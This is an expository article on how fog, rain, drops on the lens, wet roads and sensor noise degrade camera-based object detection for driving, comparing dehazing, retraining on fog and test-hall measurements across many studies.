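In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026), detectors trained on light or moderate fog sometimes matched or beat a detector trained only on very heavy fog, the heaviest level (β = 0.12, a visual range of 25 m). One possible reason is that very heavy fog hides many of the labelled objects, so the detector trains on boxes with nothing visible inside them.

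Training on fog can also make a detector worse in clear weather. FogDrive's experiment didn't measure this, because it never tested the fog-trained detectors on clear images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, the drone detector trained on an equal mixture of clear and foggy images scored 0.515 mAP@0.5:0.95 in clear weather, compared with 0.567 for the one trained only on clear images. The gap in recall was smaller, 0.896 against 0.919. A car could carry several detectors and switch between them, as *Enhancing Visual Perception* recommends, but it would need a reliable way to measure the fog.

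### Removing the fog first

Instead of retraining the detector, an engineer can try to turn the foggy image back into a clear one, a step known as dehazing. Solving Koschmieder's law for the object's own brightness gives

J = A + (I − A)/t

The program has to estimate the airlight A and the transmission t from the image. The dark channel prior, a method from 2009, relies on the fact that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph contains a pixel whose value is close to zero in at least one colour channel, because of a shadow or a strong colour. In fog, airlight raises that value to about A(1 − t). If A is 0.80 and the darkest value in a patch is 0.60, then t is about 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25.

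Panwar and colleagues compared this method with DehazeFormer, a neural network that learns to turn foggy images into clear ones from paired examples. They used DehazeFormer both as published and after further training on FogDrive's pairs. They then ran the restored images through the detector trained on clear images. The table gives mAP@0.5, with the fog-trained detectors in the last row for comparison.

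| Method | Light | Moderate | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog removal | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| DehazeFormer as published | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| DehazeFormer trained on FogDrive | 0.609 | 0.559 | 0.415 |
| Dark channel prior | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Fog-trained detector, no fog removal | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

The 0.415 is the mean of the three class scores. The best fog-removal method recovers about 50% of the loss in light fog, 43% in moderate fog and 40% in dense fog. Training on foggy images recovers all of the loss in light and moderate fog and 89% in dense fog.

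The restoration itself is a more likely cause of this ceiling than information destroyed by the fog, which is Panwar and colleagues' explanation. Lost information can't be the main reason, because the fog-trained detector gets much better results from the same foggy pixels. Dividing by t magnifies every error along with the object. At t = 0.05, a rounding error of one brightness level becomes an error of 20 levels. An error in the estimate of t also changes the car's contrast. The restored image then contains patterns that were absent from the clear-trained detector's training data, so some distribution shift remains.

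The most accurate restoration was not the most useful one. Panwar and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared difference between restored and clear pixels, and it rises by 10 decibels when that difference is ten times smaller. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

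In light fog, the DehazeFormer trained on FogDrive reached 26.4 decibels, while the dark channel prior reached only 13.0. By SSIM, the dark channel prior's images were less similar to the clear images than the untreated foggy ones were (0.648 against 0.746). The dark channel prior still gave the detector a better input in light and dense fog and a practically equal one in moderate fog.

PSNR averages error over the whole frame, and a car 50 m away covers only about 300 of the 1.2 million pixels in a FogDrive image. A network that minimises average error can therefore blur that car into the road with almost no loss of PSNR. The dark channel prior makes images too harsh, but it strengthens outlines. Panwar and colleagues think outlines matter more for detection than faithful colour, which is plausible, although they did not test the effect of contrast separately.

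Similarity to the clear image still has some value. When DehazeFormer was trained on FogDrive's pairs, its restorations became more accurate and the detector's mAP in dense fog rose from 0.327 to 0.415. But PSNR and SSIM are poor guides for choosing between methods, and it is better to test each method directly with the detector.

Other studies also find partial recovery. *PhysDNet* (2026) added fog with β = 0.06 to real driving images and tested a ready-made YOLOv8 detector. Its best network recovered 55% of the detection performance lost to fog, and the strongest recent competitor recovered 43%. The loss was only about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 42 points in FogDrive at the same β. The two tests used different images and differently trained detectors, so β alone does not determine how much performance falls.

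*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that fog removal helped three versions of a drone detector, mainly in moderate and severe fog. But poor fog removal can make detection worse. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) reported that two weaker methods lowered AP by 3 to 8 points on hazy aerial images, apparently because they left haze behind or added false textures.

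### Results in real fog

Mohamed and Huang tested their detectors on 1,140 photographs of real fog from Seeing Through Fog, a European driving dataset. The detector trained on clear Waymo photographs scored 0.065 mAP, about a fifth of its score on clear Waymo images. A detector trained on part of the real fog set scored 0.255 on a held-out part.

Like FogDrive, both results suggest that a detector trained in clear weather does badly in fog, and that training on the target conditions recovers a great deal of the lost performance. They do not show how much of the loss the fog caused, because the camera, the region and the traffic also changed. The 0.255 score also comes from only about 170 test images, whereas the 0.065 score covers all 1,140. A detector trained on clear images from the same European cameras would be a fairer baseline.

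Training on synthetic fog alone gave 0.059 to 0.063 on the real photographs, no better than training on clear photographs, which conflicts with the synthetic results. FogDrive's fog-trained detectors have been tested successfully only in FogDrive's own fog.

*ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) tested fog removal on RTTS, a collection of real hazy street photographs. In light fog, a detector reached 0.57 mAP on images processed with the paper's method, higher than with the other methods it compared. This fits the finding from synthetic images that the choice of method matters. But RTTS has no clear version of each scene, so nobody can calculate what share of the accuracy lost to fog the method recovered.

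Better evidence is hard to collect. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) points out that real datasets typically lack visibility labels, so they can't be used for a controlled test like the one it ran with synthetic fog at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m. ACDC, another driving dataset, pairs foggy photographs with clear ones of the same places, but it has only about 1,000 foggy images, and the density of the fog in them is unknown. Dense fog also keeps people off the road, so each photograph contains fewer objects to detect.

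### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

Poor accuracy in fog would be less dangerous if a system's confidence fell too, because the car could then slow down or hand control to the driver. Fauzan and Surya checked whether confidence fell in their five small vision-language models, which chose between four names for the object in the red box. They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer (internal confidence) and the number it wrote when prompted to rate its confidence (stated confidence).

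Separate runs included a fifth option, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with visual ranges at the 2% threshold.

| Visual range | Correct | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
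| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |

At 3.9 m, the model did no better than random guessing, yet its stated confidence had dropped by only five points. Its internal confidence was about the same as the 82% it had for a plain grey image with a red box on it. Three of the other models behaved similarly. In the densest fog tested (visual range about 2 m), these four models had an average internal confidence between 68% and 84%. The fifth, SmolVLM2, became less confident as its accuracy fell, but it was underconfident even in light fog.

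Internal confidence still helps to pick out wrong answers in thin fog. At 62.5 m, a correct answer from Qwen3-VL-2B had a higher confidence than a wrong one 98% of the time. At 2 m, the figure was 53%, little better than chance. A confidence threshold would therefore stop working in dense fog, where it is most needed.

Fauzan and Surya also told Qwen3-VL-2B in the prompt to give a low confidence score if the image was too unclear, but this did not help. In the densest fog, its confidence averaged 96%, and 22% of its answers were right.

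The option that mentions an unclear image worked much better. At 7.8 m, the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. But the result depends on the wording, as the last column of the table shows, and on the type of question. When the models were asked whether the object was, for example, a car, the same four chose "too unclear" at most 10% of the time at 7.8 m. In the densest fog they answered "no" to almost everything, with an internal confidence above 90%. SmolVLM2, by contrast, chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clear images in the naming task.

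The models have only 2 to 5 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. The fog is synthetic, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. A detector can return no box, but these models had to pick an answer unless they had an option to decline. Fauzan and Surya suggest measuring visibility separately and withholding the question when the image is too foggy, but they have not tested this.

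## Rain as four separate effects

Measuring visibility, which Fauzan and Surya suggest as a safeguard in fog, would help less in rain. Rain usually lowers the contrast of distant objects only slightly, and a visibility reading does not measure its other effects on the image. Drops falling close to the camera leave streaks, and drops on the lens or windscreen blur part of the view. Water on the road reflects cars and lamps, and tyres throw it up as spray.

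| Effect | Change in the image | Dependence on distance | Duration | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling streaks | Thin pale lines | The drops are within a few metres, but small distant objects suffer most | One frame | A brief miss |
| Rain veil | Lower contrast | Grows with distance | As long as the rain | Misses of distant objects |
| Lens drops | A blurred or distorted patch | Covers the same part of the image at every distance | Until something removes the drop | A long run of misses in one place |
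| Wet surfaces | Reflections, glare and spray | Reflections grow stronger with distance; spray hangs behind vehicles | Reflections outlast the rain | Badly placed boxes, false alarms, hidden vehicles |

### Rain rate and drop size

Rain rate is the depth of water that would collect on level ground in an hour. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) describes about 10 mm/h as moderate rain and more than 50 mm/h as heavy. Outside the tropics, rates above 200 mm/h usually last only a few minutes. Raindrops are 0.1 to 10 mm across and fall at up to 10 metres per second.

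Larger drops fall faster. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GSRAIN*, a method for adding rain to reconstructed driving scenes, fitted a curve to measured fall speeds:

v = −0.342D² + 3.379D + 0.340

where D is the diameter in millimetres and v is in metres per second. A 1 mm drop falls at about 3.4 m/s and a 2 mm drop at 5.7 m/s.

In their measurements, rain falling at 8.5 mm/h had 1,190 drops in each cubic metre of air, with an average diameter of about 0.8 mm and a combined volume of only about half a millilitre. Rain falling at 1.2 mm/h had 271 drops per cubic metre.

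Two showers with the same rain rate can look different to a camera because one may have many small drops and the other a few large ones. A 2 mm drop holds eight times as much water as a 1 mm drop and falls 1.7 times as fast, so it adds as much to the rain rate as about 14 of the smaller drops. Together, those 14 drops block more than three times as much light as the large drop, but the large drop leaves a more visible streak.

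### Falling streaks

A raindrop moves while the camera's shutter is open, so it appears as a line. The line's length is the drop's fall speed multiplied by the exposure time. A 2 mm drop falling at 5.73 m/s leaves a 29 mm line in a 5-millisecond exposure.

A drop of diameter D falling at speed v covers any one point of its path for only a fraction D/(vT) of the exposure time T. This fraction determines how opaque the streak looks. The table gives both values for a 2 mm drop falling 1 m in front of a camera like FogDrive's, with a focal length of 537 pixels.

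| Exposure | Streak length | Length in the image | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 11 mm | 6 px | 17% |
| 5 ms | 29 mm | 15 px | 7% |
| 50 ms | 287 mm | 154 px | 0.7% |

A raindrop appears as a short, distinct streak in a short exposure, but a long exposure smears it into an almost invisible line. Halder and colleagues use exposures of 2 and 5 ms for their two datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues use 50 ms, so the same shower would look very different in their simulations.

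A raindrop bends light from a field of view about 165° wide into the camera. That view usually includes some sky, so the drop's streak is brighter than a dark car behind it and hard to see against a bright background. If the car has a brightness of 0.10 and the light from the drop has a brightness of 0.80, a streak with 7% opacity raises the car's pixels to about 0.15. The car remains visible, but the streak adds a false edge.

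Only nearby drops make separate streaks. A drop fills one pixel at a distance of f × D, or about 1.1 m for a 2 mm drop and this camera. Halder and colleagues calculated that even in rain of 50 mm/h, only 1.24% of drops would cover a full pixel in the camera used for KITTI, a German driving dataset. A sharper camera resolves drops farther away, up to about 3 m in Wang and colleagues' simulation.

A rain streak can hide more of a distant object than of a near one, because the distant object is smaller in the image. A 15-pixel streak could cross most of a pedestrian 50 m away, who is 18 pixels tall, but would cover little of one 10 m away, who is 91 pixels tall.

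At 30 frames per second, the drop falls another 19 cm before the next frame, so each frame has a new pattern of streaks and a missed detection may last only one frame. Software that tracks objects across frames can often make up for such a short miss.

Many real photographs of rain show no streaks. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), Tremblay, Halder and colleagues examined rainy images from nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. They saw dark scenes, heavy cloud and out-of-focus drops on the lens, but no falling rain.

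### The rain veil

Drops too far away to make streaks still scatter light. Thousands of them along a line of sight weaken the light from an object and add airlight, just as fog does. Halder and colleagues calculate the extinction coefficient from the rain rate R in mm/h:

β = 0.312 × R^0.67 per kilometre

They do not state the unit of distance, but it is probably kilometres, because metres would give a visual range of about 2 m in ordinary rain. Wang and colleagues' drop counts also support this. At 8.5 mm/h, the drops in a cubic metre have a combined cross-section of about 700 square millimetres. Large drops remove roughly twice the light that hits them, because they also bend light passing close to their edges. That gives β ≈ 0.0014 per metre, close to the 0.0013 per metre that the formula gives if its distances are in kilometres.

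The table compares rain with two of FogDrive's fog levels, using a 5% threshold for visual range.

| Condition | β per metre | Visual range | Contrast left at 50 m | Contrast left at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 10 mm/h | 0.0015 | 2,050 m | 93% | 86% |
| Rain, 50 mm/h | 0.0043 | 700 m | 81% | 65% |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 0.0068 | 440 m | 71% | 51% |
| Rain, 200 mm/h | 0.0109 | 280 m | 58% | 34% |
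| Light fog | 0.018 | 165 m | 41% | 17% |
| Moderate fog | 0.030 | 100 m | 22% | 5% |

By this formula, rain would have to fall at more than 400 mm/h to match FogDrive's light fog. The veil may be even weaker for a camera than in the table, because light that bends around a large drop changes direction so little that much of it still reaches the right pixel.

Fog is much more opaque than rain because its water is in far smaller droplets. Splitting a 1 mm drop into 0.01 mm droplets produces a million droplets with a combined cross-section 100 times as large, so the same amount of water blocks 100 times as much light.

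The veil lasts as long as the rain and affects distant objects most. In heavy rain, a car 50 m away keeps about four-fifths of its contrast, which in daylight is usually far above the sensor noise. If the veil alone makes a detector miss that car, the cause is more likely to be distribution shift than information loss. The formula covers only raindrops, so it underestimates the contrast loss when mist forms during rain.

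### Drops on the glass

Drops on a lens or windscreen can hide, distort or blur an object (Hao, You and colleagues, 2019, *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal*). The drops also vary much more in shape, size and position than streaks of falling rain do.

A drop on glass has a flat back and a curved front, so it acts like a small magnifying lens and bends light from a wide part of the street towards the camera. A camera focused on the drop would record a tiny, upside-down picture of the street inside it. A driving camera focuses much further away, so the picture blurs into a smooth patch that mixes light from the sky, the road and the buildings.

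The size of the patch depends on the drop, the lens opening and the distance between them. Suppose the windscreen is 50 mm in front of a lens with an opening 3 mm wide, focused far away. For a focal length of 537 pixels, a drop of diameter D affects a patch with a width of about

537 × (D + 3 mm) / 50 mm

A 3 mm drop then affects a patch 64 pixels wide, which is enough to cover a whole pedestrian 25 m away, who is 37 pixels tall, but only part of one 10 m away.

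A small drop can't completely hide anything from this camera. A 1 mm drop covers only a ninth of the area of the lens opening, so at least 89% of the light for every pixel still passes around it, and the drop leaves a faint smudge 43 pixels wide. A drop wider than the opening can block all the direct light at the centre of its patch, and then no amount of training will let a detector find an object there in that frame.

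Drops on a camera mounted outside a car sit much closer to the lens opening. At 10 mm instead of 50 mm, the 1 mm drop makes a smudge about 215 pixels wide, with the same small loss of direct light. Many such smudges together can lower the contrast of most of the image. Focusing closer or narrowing the lens opening makes each smudge smaller but more distinct, and a narrower opening also admits less light.

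Lens drops last much longer than streaks. If a wiper sweeps the glass once a second, a drop can stay in place for up to 30 frames at 30 frames per second. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 m in that time. A tracker that can bridge one missing frame may lose an object hidden for 30. The wiper blade also blocks the view briefly. Without a wiper, the drop stays until it runs off, blows away or dries.

Few experiments seem to have separated the effect of drops on the lens from the other effects of rain. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal came close in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), where they blew a curtain of air across a camera lens on a research car. They recorded a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each of three conditions and ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, on the images.

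| Condition | Frames with the pedestrian detected |
|---|---|
| Dry | 100% |
| Rain, no air curtain | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air curtain | 41.6% |

The air curtain removes drops from the lens but does not change the grey light, the wet road or the rain further away. If the rain was equally heavy in both rainy recordings, drops on the lens caused at least the 33-percentage-point difference between them. The remaining misses could come from drops the air failed to remove or from other effects of rain. Sabry and colleagues give no rain rate and tested one small detector in one set of recordings, so the size of the effect may not apply to other cameras.

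A simple control would be to film the same scene with two cameras, one behind wet glass and one behind dry glass. The differences between the recordings would come mainly from the drops.

### Wet roads and spray

Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions. A film of water fills its rough surface and makes it behave more like a mirror, so the road looks dark in some places and very bright where it reflects a lamp or the sky. A reflection may also replace the dark shadow under a car, which detectors use as a cue in dry weather.

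The reflection is stronger for distant objects, because their light meets the water at a shallower angle. For a camera 1.5 m above the road and a headlamp 0.7 m above it, the standard reflection equations give a reflectance for still water of about 27% when the headlamp is 10 m away and 76% when it is 50 m away. Ripples spread the reflection into a long vertical smear.

A detector may report a car's reflection as a second vehicle, which is a false alarm, or it may draw one box around both the car and its reflection. In still water, a distant car and its reflection have almost the same height in the image. A box around both is about twice as tall as the true box, so its IoU is about 0.5. KITTI's usual rule for cars requires 0.7, so this box would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

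Retraining may correct many of these errors, since the car itself is still clearly visible. But when glare from sunlight or a headlamp reflected off the road drives the pixels to their maximum value, any object in that area is lost from the image. Both effects can last as long as the road stays wet, even after the rain has stopped.

**Spray** forms when tyres lift water from the road and break it into a cloud behind the vehicle. The cloud acts like a small bank of fog that moves with the traffic, and its density depends on the vehicle's speed and type. A following car most needs to detect the vehicle ahead, but spray hides that vehicle and leaves new drops on the following car's windscreen.

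*SemanticSpray++* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2024) provides labels for recordings of a car and a van driving on a wet airfield at 50 to 130 km/h. The test car followed 20 to 30 m behind. A medium-sized YOLOv8 trained on everyday photographs reached 74.3% mAP@0.5, and one trained on driving images reached 74.4%.

Adding a tracker to the second copy raised its score to 79.5%, which suggests that some of the misses were short enough for the tracker to fill in. Piroli and colleagues also estimated the leading vehicle's position when it was hidden, using the frames before and after in which it was visible. A vehicle completely hidden by spray therefore counts as a miss, as does a car hidden by fog in FogDrive.

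A single vehicle at 20 to 30 m on an empty airfield should be easy to detect, so the scores suggest that wet conditions had a considerable effect. They do not isolate the effect of spray, because the recordings also contain wiper blades and reflected sunlight, and Piroli and colleagues report no camera result without spray for comparison.

### Simulated rain and what real rain corrected

In 2019, Halder and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how detection changes with rain rate. They added simulated weather to 7,480 KITTI photographs and tested six detectors, including Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv2. The altered photographs kept their original labels, so each clear image could be paired with its rainy versions.

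Their program first added the rain veil, based on the distance of each pixel. It then simulated the path of each drop at least 1 mm wide, took a matching streak from a library of rendered streaks, and adjusted the streak's brightness and focus. Finally, it restored the picture's average brightness, as automatic exposure would. It did not draw lens drops, splashes or wet surfaces.

Halder and colleagues tested detectors at seven rain rates from 1 to 200 mm/h and seven fog levels with visual ranges from 750 m down to 30 m. At 200 mm/h, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather mAP, and three lost 25 to 30%. Accuracy fell steadily as fog grew denser but varied erratically with rain.

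The difference fits the physics, since fog weakens the furthest objects first, whereas a rain streak may cross a pedestrian in one picture and miss them in the next. However, such chance differences should largely average out over 7,480 pictures, so they may not fully explain an uneven curve.

Rain did more damage to semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class such as "road" or "car". On 2,995 street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, segmentation accuracy fell by at least 30% in heavy fog and by almost 60% in heavy rain. The accuracy of one network, ESPNet, fell by 85% in rain of 200 mm/h. A thin streak that barely affects a detector's box can change the class assigned to many pixels. Halder and colleagues suggest that the networks misclassify pixels because of the patterns the streaks make.

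Tremblay and colleagues extended this work a year later and tested YOLOv2 on real nuScenes images. Its mAP was 32.5% in clear weather and 16.3% in rain, though another table in the same paper gives 24.7% and 11.1%. In either case, the detector lost about half its accuracy.

Simulated streaks and veil caused a smaller loss even in an extreme storm. On nuScenes images with added rain, YOLOv2 fell from 34.6% to 20.4% at 200 mm/h, a relative loss of 41%. The real images showed no falling rain and probably didn't come from storms that intense. Streaks therefore can't explain most of the real loss. Lens drops, poor light and wet surfaces are more plausible causes, although the clear and rainy images also came from different scenes.

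Tremblay and colleagues then used CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to give clear photographs a rainy look. It added wet roads and gloomy skies but sometimes drew impossible reflections, such as a pole reflected in the road where no pole stood. It also blurred whole images, because it couldn't separate the scenes in its training photographs from the raindrops on the lens.

Combining this wet look with simulated streaks reduced YOLOv2's mAP to 7.5% at 100 mm/h, much lower than with streaks and veil alone at 200 mm/h. The result suggests that wetness and darkness matter a great deal, but CycleGAN's blur may have caused part of the loss.

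Training on the simulated rain helped only a little in real rain. The best version raised YOLOv2's mAP from 16.3% to 19.7%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. The same kind of training raised mAP from 7.5% to 21.7% in simulated rain of 100 mm/h with the wet look, so a detector can learn to handle the rain in its training images without learning to handle drops on a real lens.

More recent studies agree that rain reduces accuracy but differ on how it compares with fog. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that the small detector YOLOv8n lost 29% of its mAP in rain, 58% at night and nothing measurable in fog. The fog in that study's images may have been much thinner than FogDrive's. Comparing rain with fog means little without the rain rate and the visual range.

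Wang and colleagues tested two newer YOLO models in their simulated rain. Detection confidence for a pale car near the camera stayed at about 0.85. For a darker car further away, it fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.4 as the rain increased to 12 mm/h, and one model mistook the car for a truck. A veil should affect the distant car more, but the size of the drop is suspicious because, according to the extinction formula, an object 50 m away keeps 92% of its contrast at 12 mm/h. They set the veil's opacity to a fixed value instead of calculating it from measured extinction, so it may be too strong.

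### Measured rain in a test hall

A test hall avoids some of these doubts because real water falls in front of a real camera. *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of a vehicle and a pedestrian dummy in the indoor hall of CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. The team moved the targets from 5 to 50 m away in 5 m steps and recorded them in rain of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 mm/h. For fog, they filled the hall until visibility was about 8 m, then recorded as visibility rose to 100 m.

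The tests used YOLO11x, a large YOLO model, and DETR, a detector that compares all parts of an image with one another before placing its boxes. Neither had extra training on the hall's images. The table gives the paper's confidence scores for the pedestrian in severe conditions, with a dry result for comparison. The detectors ignored any box that scored below 0.5.

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
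|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | No detection | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | No detection | 0.87 |
| Fog, 100 m visibility | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, 30 m visibility | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, 10 m visibility | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The effect of rain became noticeable at 30 m and grew with distance. The veil alone is unlikely to explain this. Rain of 80 mm/h should leave a pedestrian at 50 m with about 75% of their contrast, yet YOLO11x found the pedestrian at 20 m in fog that should leave only 55%. The nearer pedestrian is also much larger in the image, so streaks and blur would hide less of their outline. Fadl and colleagues add that reflections on the wet floor could reduce confidence for cars.

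In the densest fog, both detectors still found the pedestrian dummy at roughly the visual range. But the meter measured visibility at one place, and the fog moved around the hall, so the air between the camera and the dummy may have been clearer than the meter indicated.

Fadl and colleagues report confidence scores but not recall or mAP. A score of 0.87 from DETR is not necessarily more reliable than 0.51 from YOLO11x, because the two models' confidence scales may differ. The study used 20 nearly identical images for each rainy setting, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform with other pedestrians and backgrounds.

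Artificial rain can also differ from its stated rate. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA's outdoor rain field, which is separate from the hall. Settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced average rates of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN, a French fog and rain facility, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h.

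The rate also varies from place to place. Xia and colleagues took measurements at 45 points in a rain field of 2.4 by 7.2 m and calculated an equivalent natural rain rate for different paths through it. Two of the paths they judged most suitable for tests had equivalent rates of 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. Moving a camera or a target by a metre or two can therefore change the rain rate between them.

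## Sensor noise and how weather makes it matter

Fog and rain change the light before it enters the lens. Sensor noise arises afterwards, when the camera turns the light into numbers, so it is present on clear days too. It rarely hides anything in good light, but bad weather makes it matter by shrinking the difference between an object and its background until the noise is about as large.

### Three kinds of noise

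Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average may collect 93 in one frame and 108 in the next. This variation is called shot noise. Its standard deviation, or typical size, is √N for an average of N electrons, so a pixel's count varies by about 10% at 100 electrons and about 1% at 10,000.

Read noise comes from the circuits that measure the charge and is often a few electrons, however much light the pixel collects. *Joint Defogging and Demosaicking* (Lee, Hirakawa and Nguyen, 2016) distinguishes these two random kinds of noise from fixed-pattern noise, which comes from small differences between pixels. Fixed-pattern noise repeats in every frame, so a manufacturer can measure the pattern and subtract most of it.

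Shot noise and read noise are independent, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. With a read noise of r electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

For detection, the relevant signal is the difference in electrons between the object and its background. This difference replaces N in the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio, while N in the denominator is still the total light in the pixel.

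### Exposure, gain and low light

A longer exposure collects more electrons. With a read noise of 3 electrons, four times the exposure raises a pixel from 100 electrons to 400 and about doubles its SNR, from 9.6 to 19.8. The benefit is larger in very low light because read noise dominates there. Going from 2 electrons to 8 more than triples the SNR, from 0.6 to 1.9.

Gain, known to photographers as the ISO setting, is the factor by which the camera multiplies the signal before storing it. Raising the gain makes the picture brighter but amplifies the noise already in the signal by the same factor, so it can't improve the ratio of signal to shot noise. Pictures taken at high gain look noisy mainly because cameras use high gain when light is scarce. Higher gain does reduce the effect of rounding and of any noise added after the amplifier.

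Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested how light and gain affect the detection of people. They took 500 brightly lit people from AODRaw, a dataset of raw photographs, converted the pixel values to electrons, and thinned these out to imitate a darker scene with the correct noise. They then stored each image either at its original gain or at a gain raised to compensate for the lost light. They measured performance as the mAP@0.5:0.95 of a detector trained on raw images.

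| Average electrons per pixel on the person | Original gain | Raised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6,969 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At 3 electrons, the detector found no one at the original gain but kept about two-thirds of its score when the gain was raised. Raising the gain adds no light, so the signal must already have contained enough information to find many of these people. The detector failed at the original gain because the images were darker than its training data (distribution shift), because low gain can round different electron counts to the same output level, or both.

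In a second test, Pais and colleagues darkened bright photographs to match real low-light ones, pairing people of similar size. The detector scored 0.30 on the real photographs, 0.31 on darkened ones with matching noise and 0.33 on darkened ones without it. When the gain was also wrong, the score fell to 0.26. At these light levels, the error in overall brightness changed the score more than leaving out the noise did.

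### Averaging frames

Shot noise and read noise take new random values in every frame, so averaging several frames partly cancels them. Their standard deviation falls by a factor of √M for M frames, so averaging 16 frames reduces it to a quarter.

Averaging frames doesn't remove fog, because fog hardly changes from one frame to the next. If fog leaves a car with 22% of its contrast in each of 16 frames, the car also has 22% in the average. Averaging does reduce random noise, which makes the remaining contrast easier to detect. Fixed-pattern noise also remains after averaging, unless the camera moves and the software realigns the frames.

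Capturing 16 frames at 30 frames per second takes about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m. The software has to align the frames before averaging them, or everything that moved will blur.

A little noise can help reveal differences too small to survive rounding, such as the 0.4 levels between a dark car 100 m away and the horizon in FogDrive's dense fog. If the camera added about one level of noise before rounding, the car's pixels would round to the lower level slightly more often than the horizon's. Averaging many frames could then reveal the car.

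### The range at which an object sinks into noise

Suppose an object differs from the horizon by D brightness levels in clear air. By Koschmieder's law, fog reduces this difference to D × exp(−βd) at distance d. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ levels, and a detector needs a difference of at least k times the noise, the object reaches its limit when

D × exp(−βd) = kσ

Dividing by D and taking logarithms gives

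range = ln(D/(kσ)) / β

With D = 200, k = 5, σ = 2 and β = 0.03 per metre, D/(kσ) is 20 and the range is about 100 m. The value k = 5 is a rule of thumb from human viewing, and a particular detector may need a higher or lower value.

Panwar and colleagues use the same β for their moderate fog, which has a visual range of 100 m. The two distances agree only because the numbers chosen here make the smallest usable difference, 10 levels, equal to 5% of 200.

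Doubling the noise to 4 levels reduces the range to 77 m, and doubling the fog density reduces it to 50 m. The range falls with the logarithm of the noise, so each doubling of noise subtracts the same distance, ln(2)/β or 23 m in this fog, as long as the range stays above zero. The range is inversely proportional to fog density, so it halves each time the density doubles. Doubling the noise shortens the range by more in thinner fog, by 69 m at β = 0.01.

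Sensor noise can shorten the range exactly as much as thicker fog does, but the resulting images are very different. At β = 0.03, a noise of 8.9 levels also gives a range of 50 m.

| | Thicker fog: β = 0.06, σ = 2 | More noise: β = 0.03, σ = 8.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 50 m | 50 m |
| Difference ÷ noise at 10 m | 55 | 17 |
| Difference ÷ noise at 100 m | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Range after averaging 16 frames | 73 m | 96 m |

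The added noise harms detection of near objects more than fog does, and distant objects less. Averaging also recovers twice as many metres of detection range with the added noise as it does in fog. A simulator that replaces fog with noise can therefore match the fog's effect at only one distance.

The formula also leaves out the object's size. A detector can pool many pixels, which averages their noise within a single frame. In FogDrive's camera, a car 150 m away would cover about 33 pixels, and pooling them would reduce independent noise nearly sixfold. That might be enough to notice a faint patch beyond the formula's 100 m, but hardly enough to tell that it is a car.

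The constant σ is another simplification, because shot noise depends on brightness. Lee and colleagues point out that fog changes the brightness of a distant object's pixels because most of the light in them is airlight, which brings its own shot noise. A black car has little shot noise in clear air, but in dense fog its pixels are almost as noisy as those of the horizon. Fog therefore both weakens the car's signal and adds noise.

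### How dusk turns a fog problem into a noise problem

Visual range doesn't depend on how bright the day is, because contrast is a ratio. If the light falls to a hundredth of its original level, the car and the horizon darken by the same factor and the contrast between them stays the same. But the shot noise falls only to a tenth, so it becomes ten times as large relative to the signal.

The table covers the dark car from the fog examples, which has one-eighth of the horizon's brightness, in fog with β = 0.03. It assumes a read noise of 3 electrons, a fixed exposure and k = 5, and sets the noise at the level of the horizon, as Lee and colleagues do for distant objects in fog.

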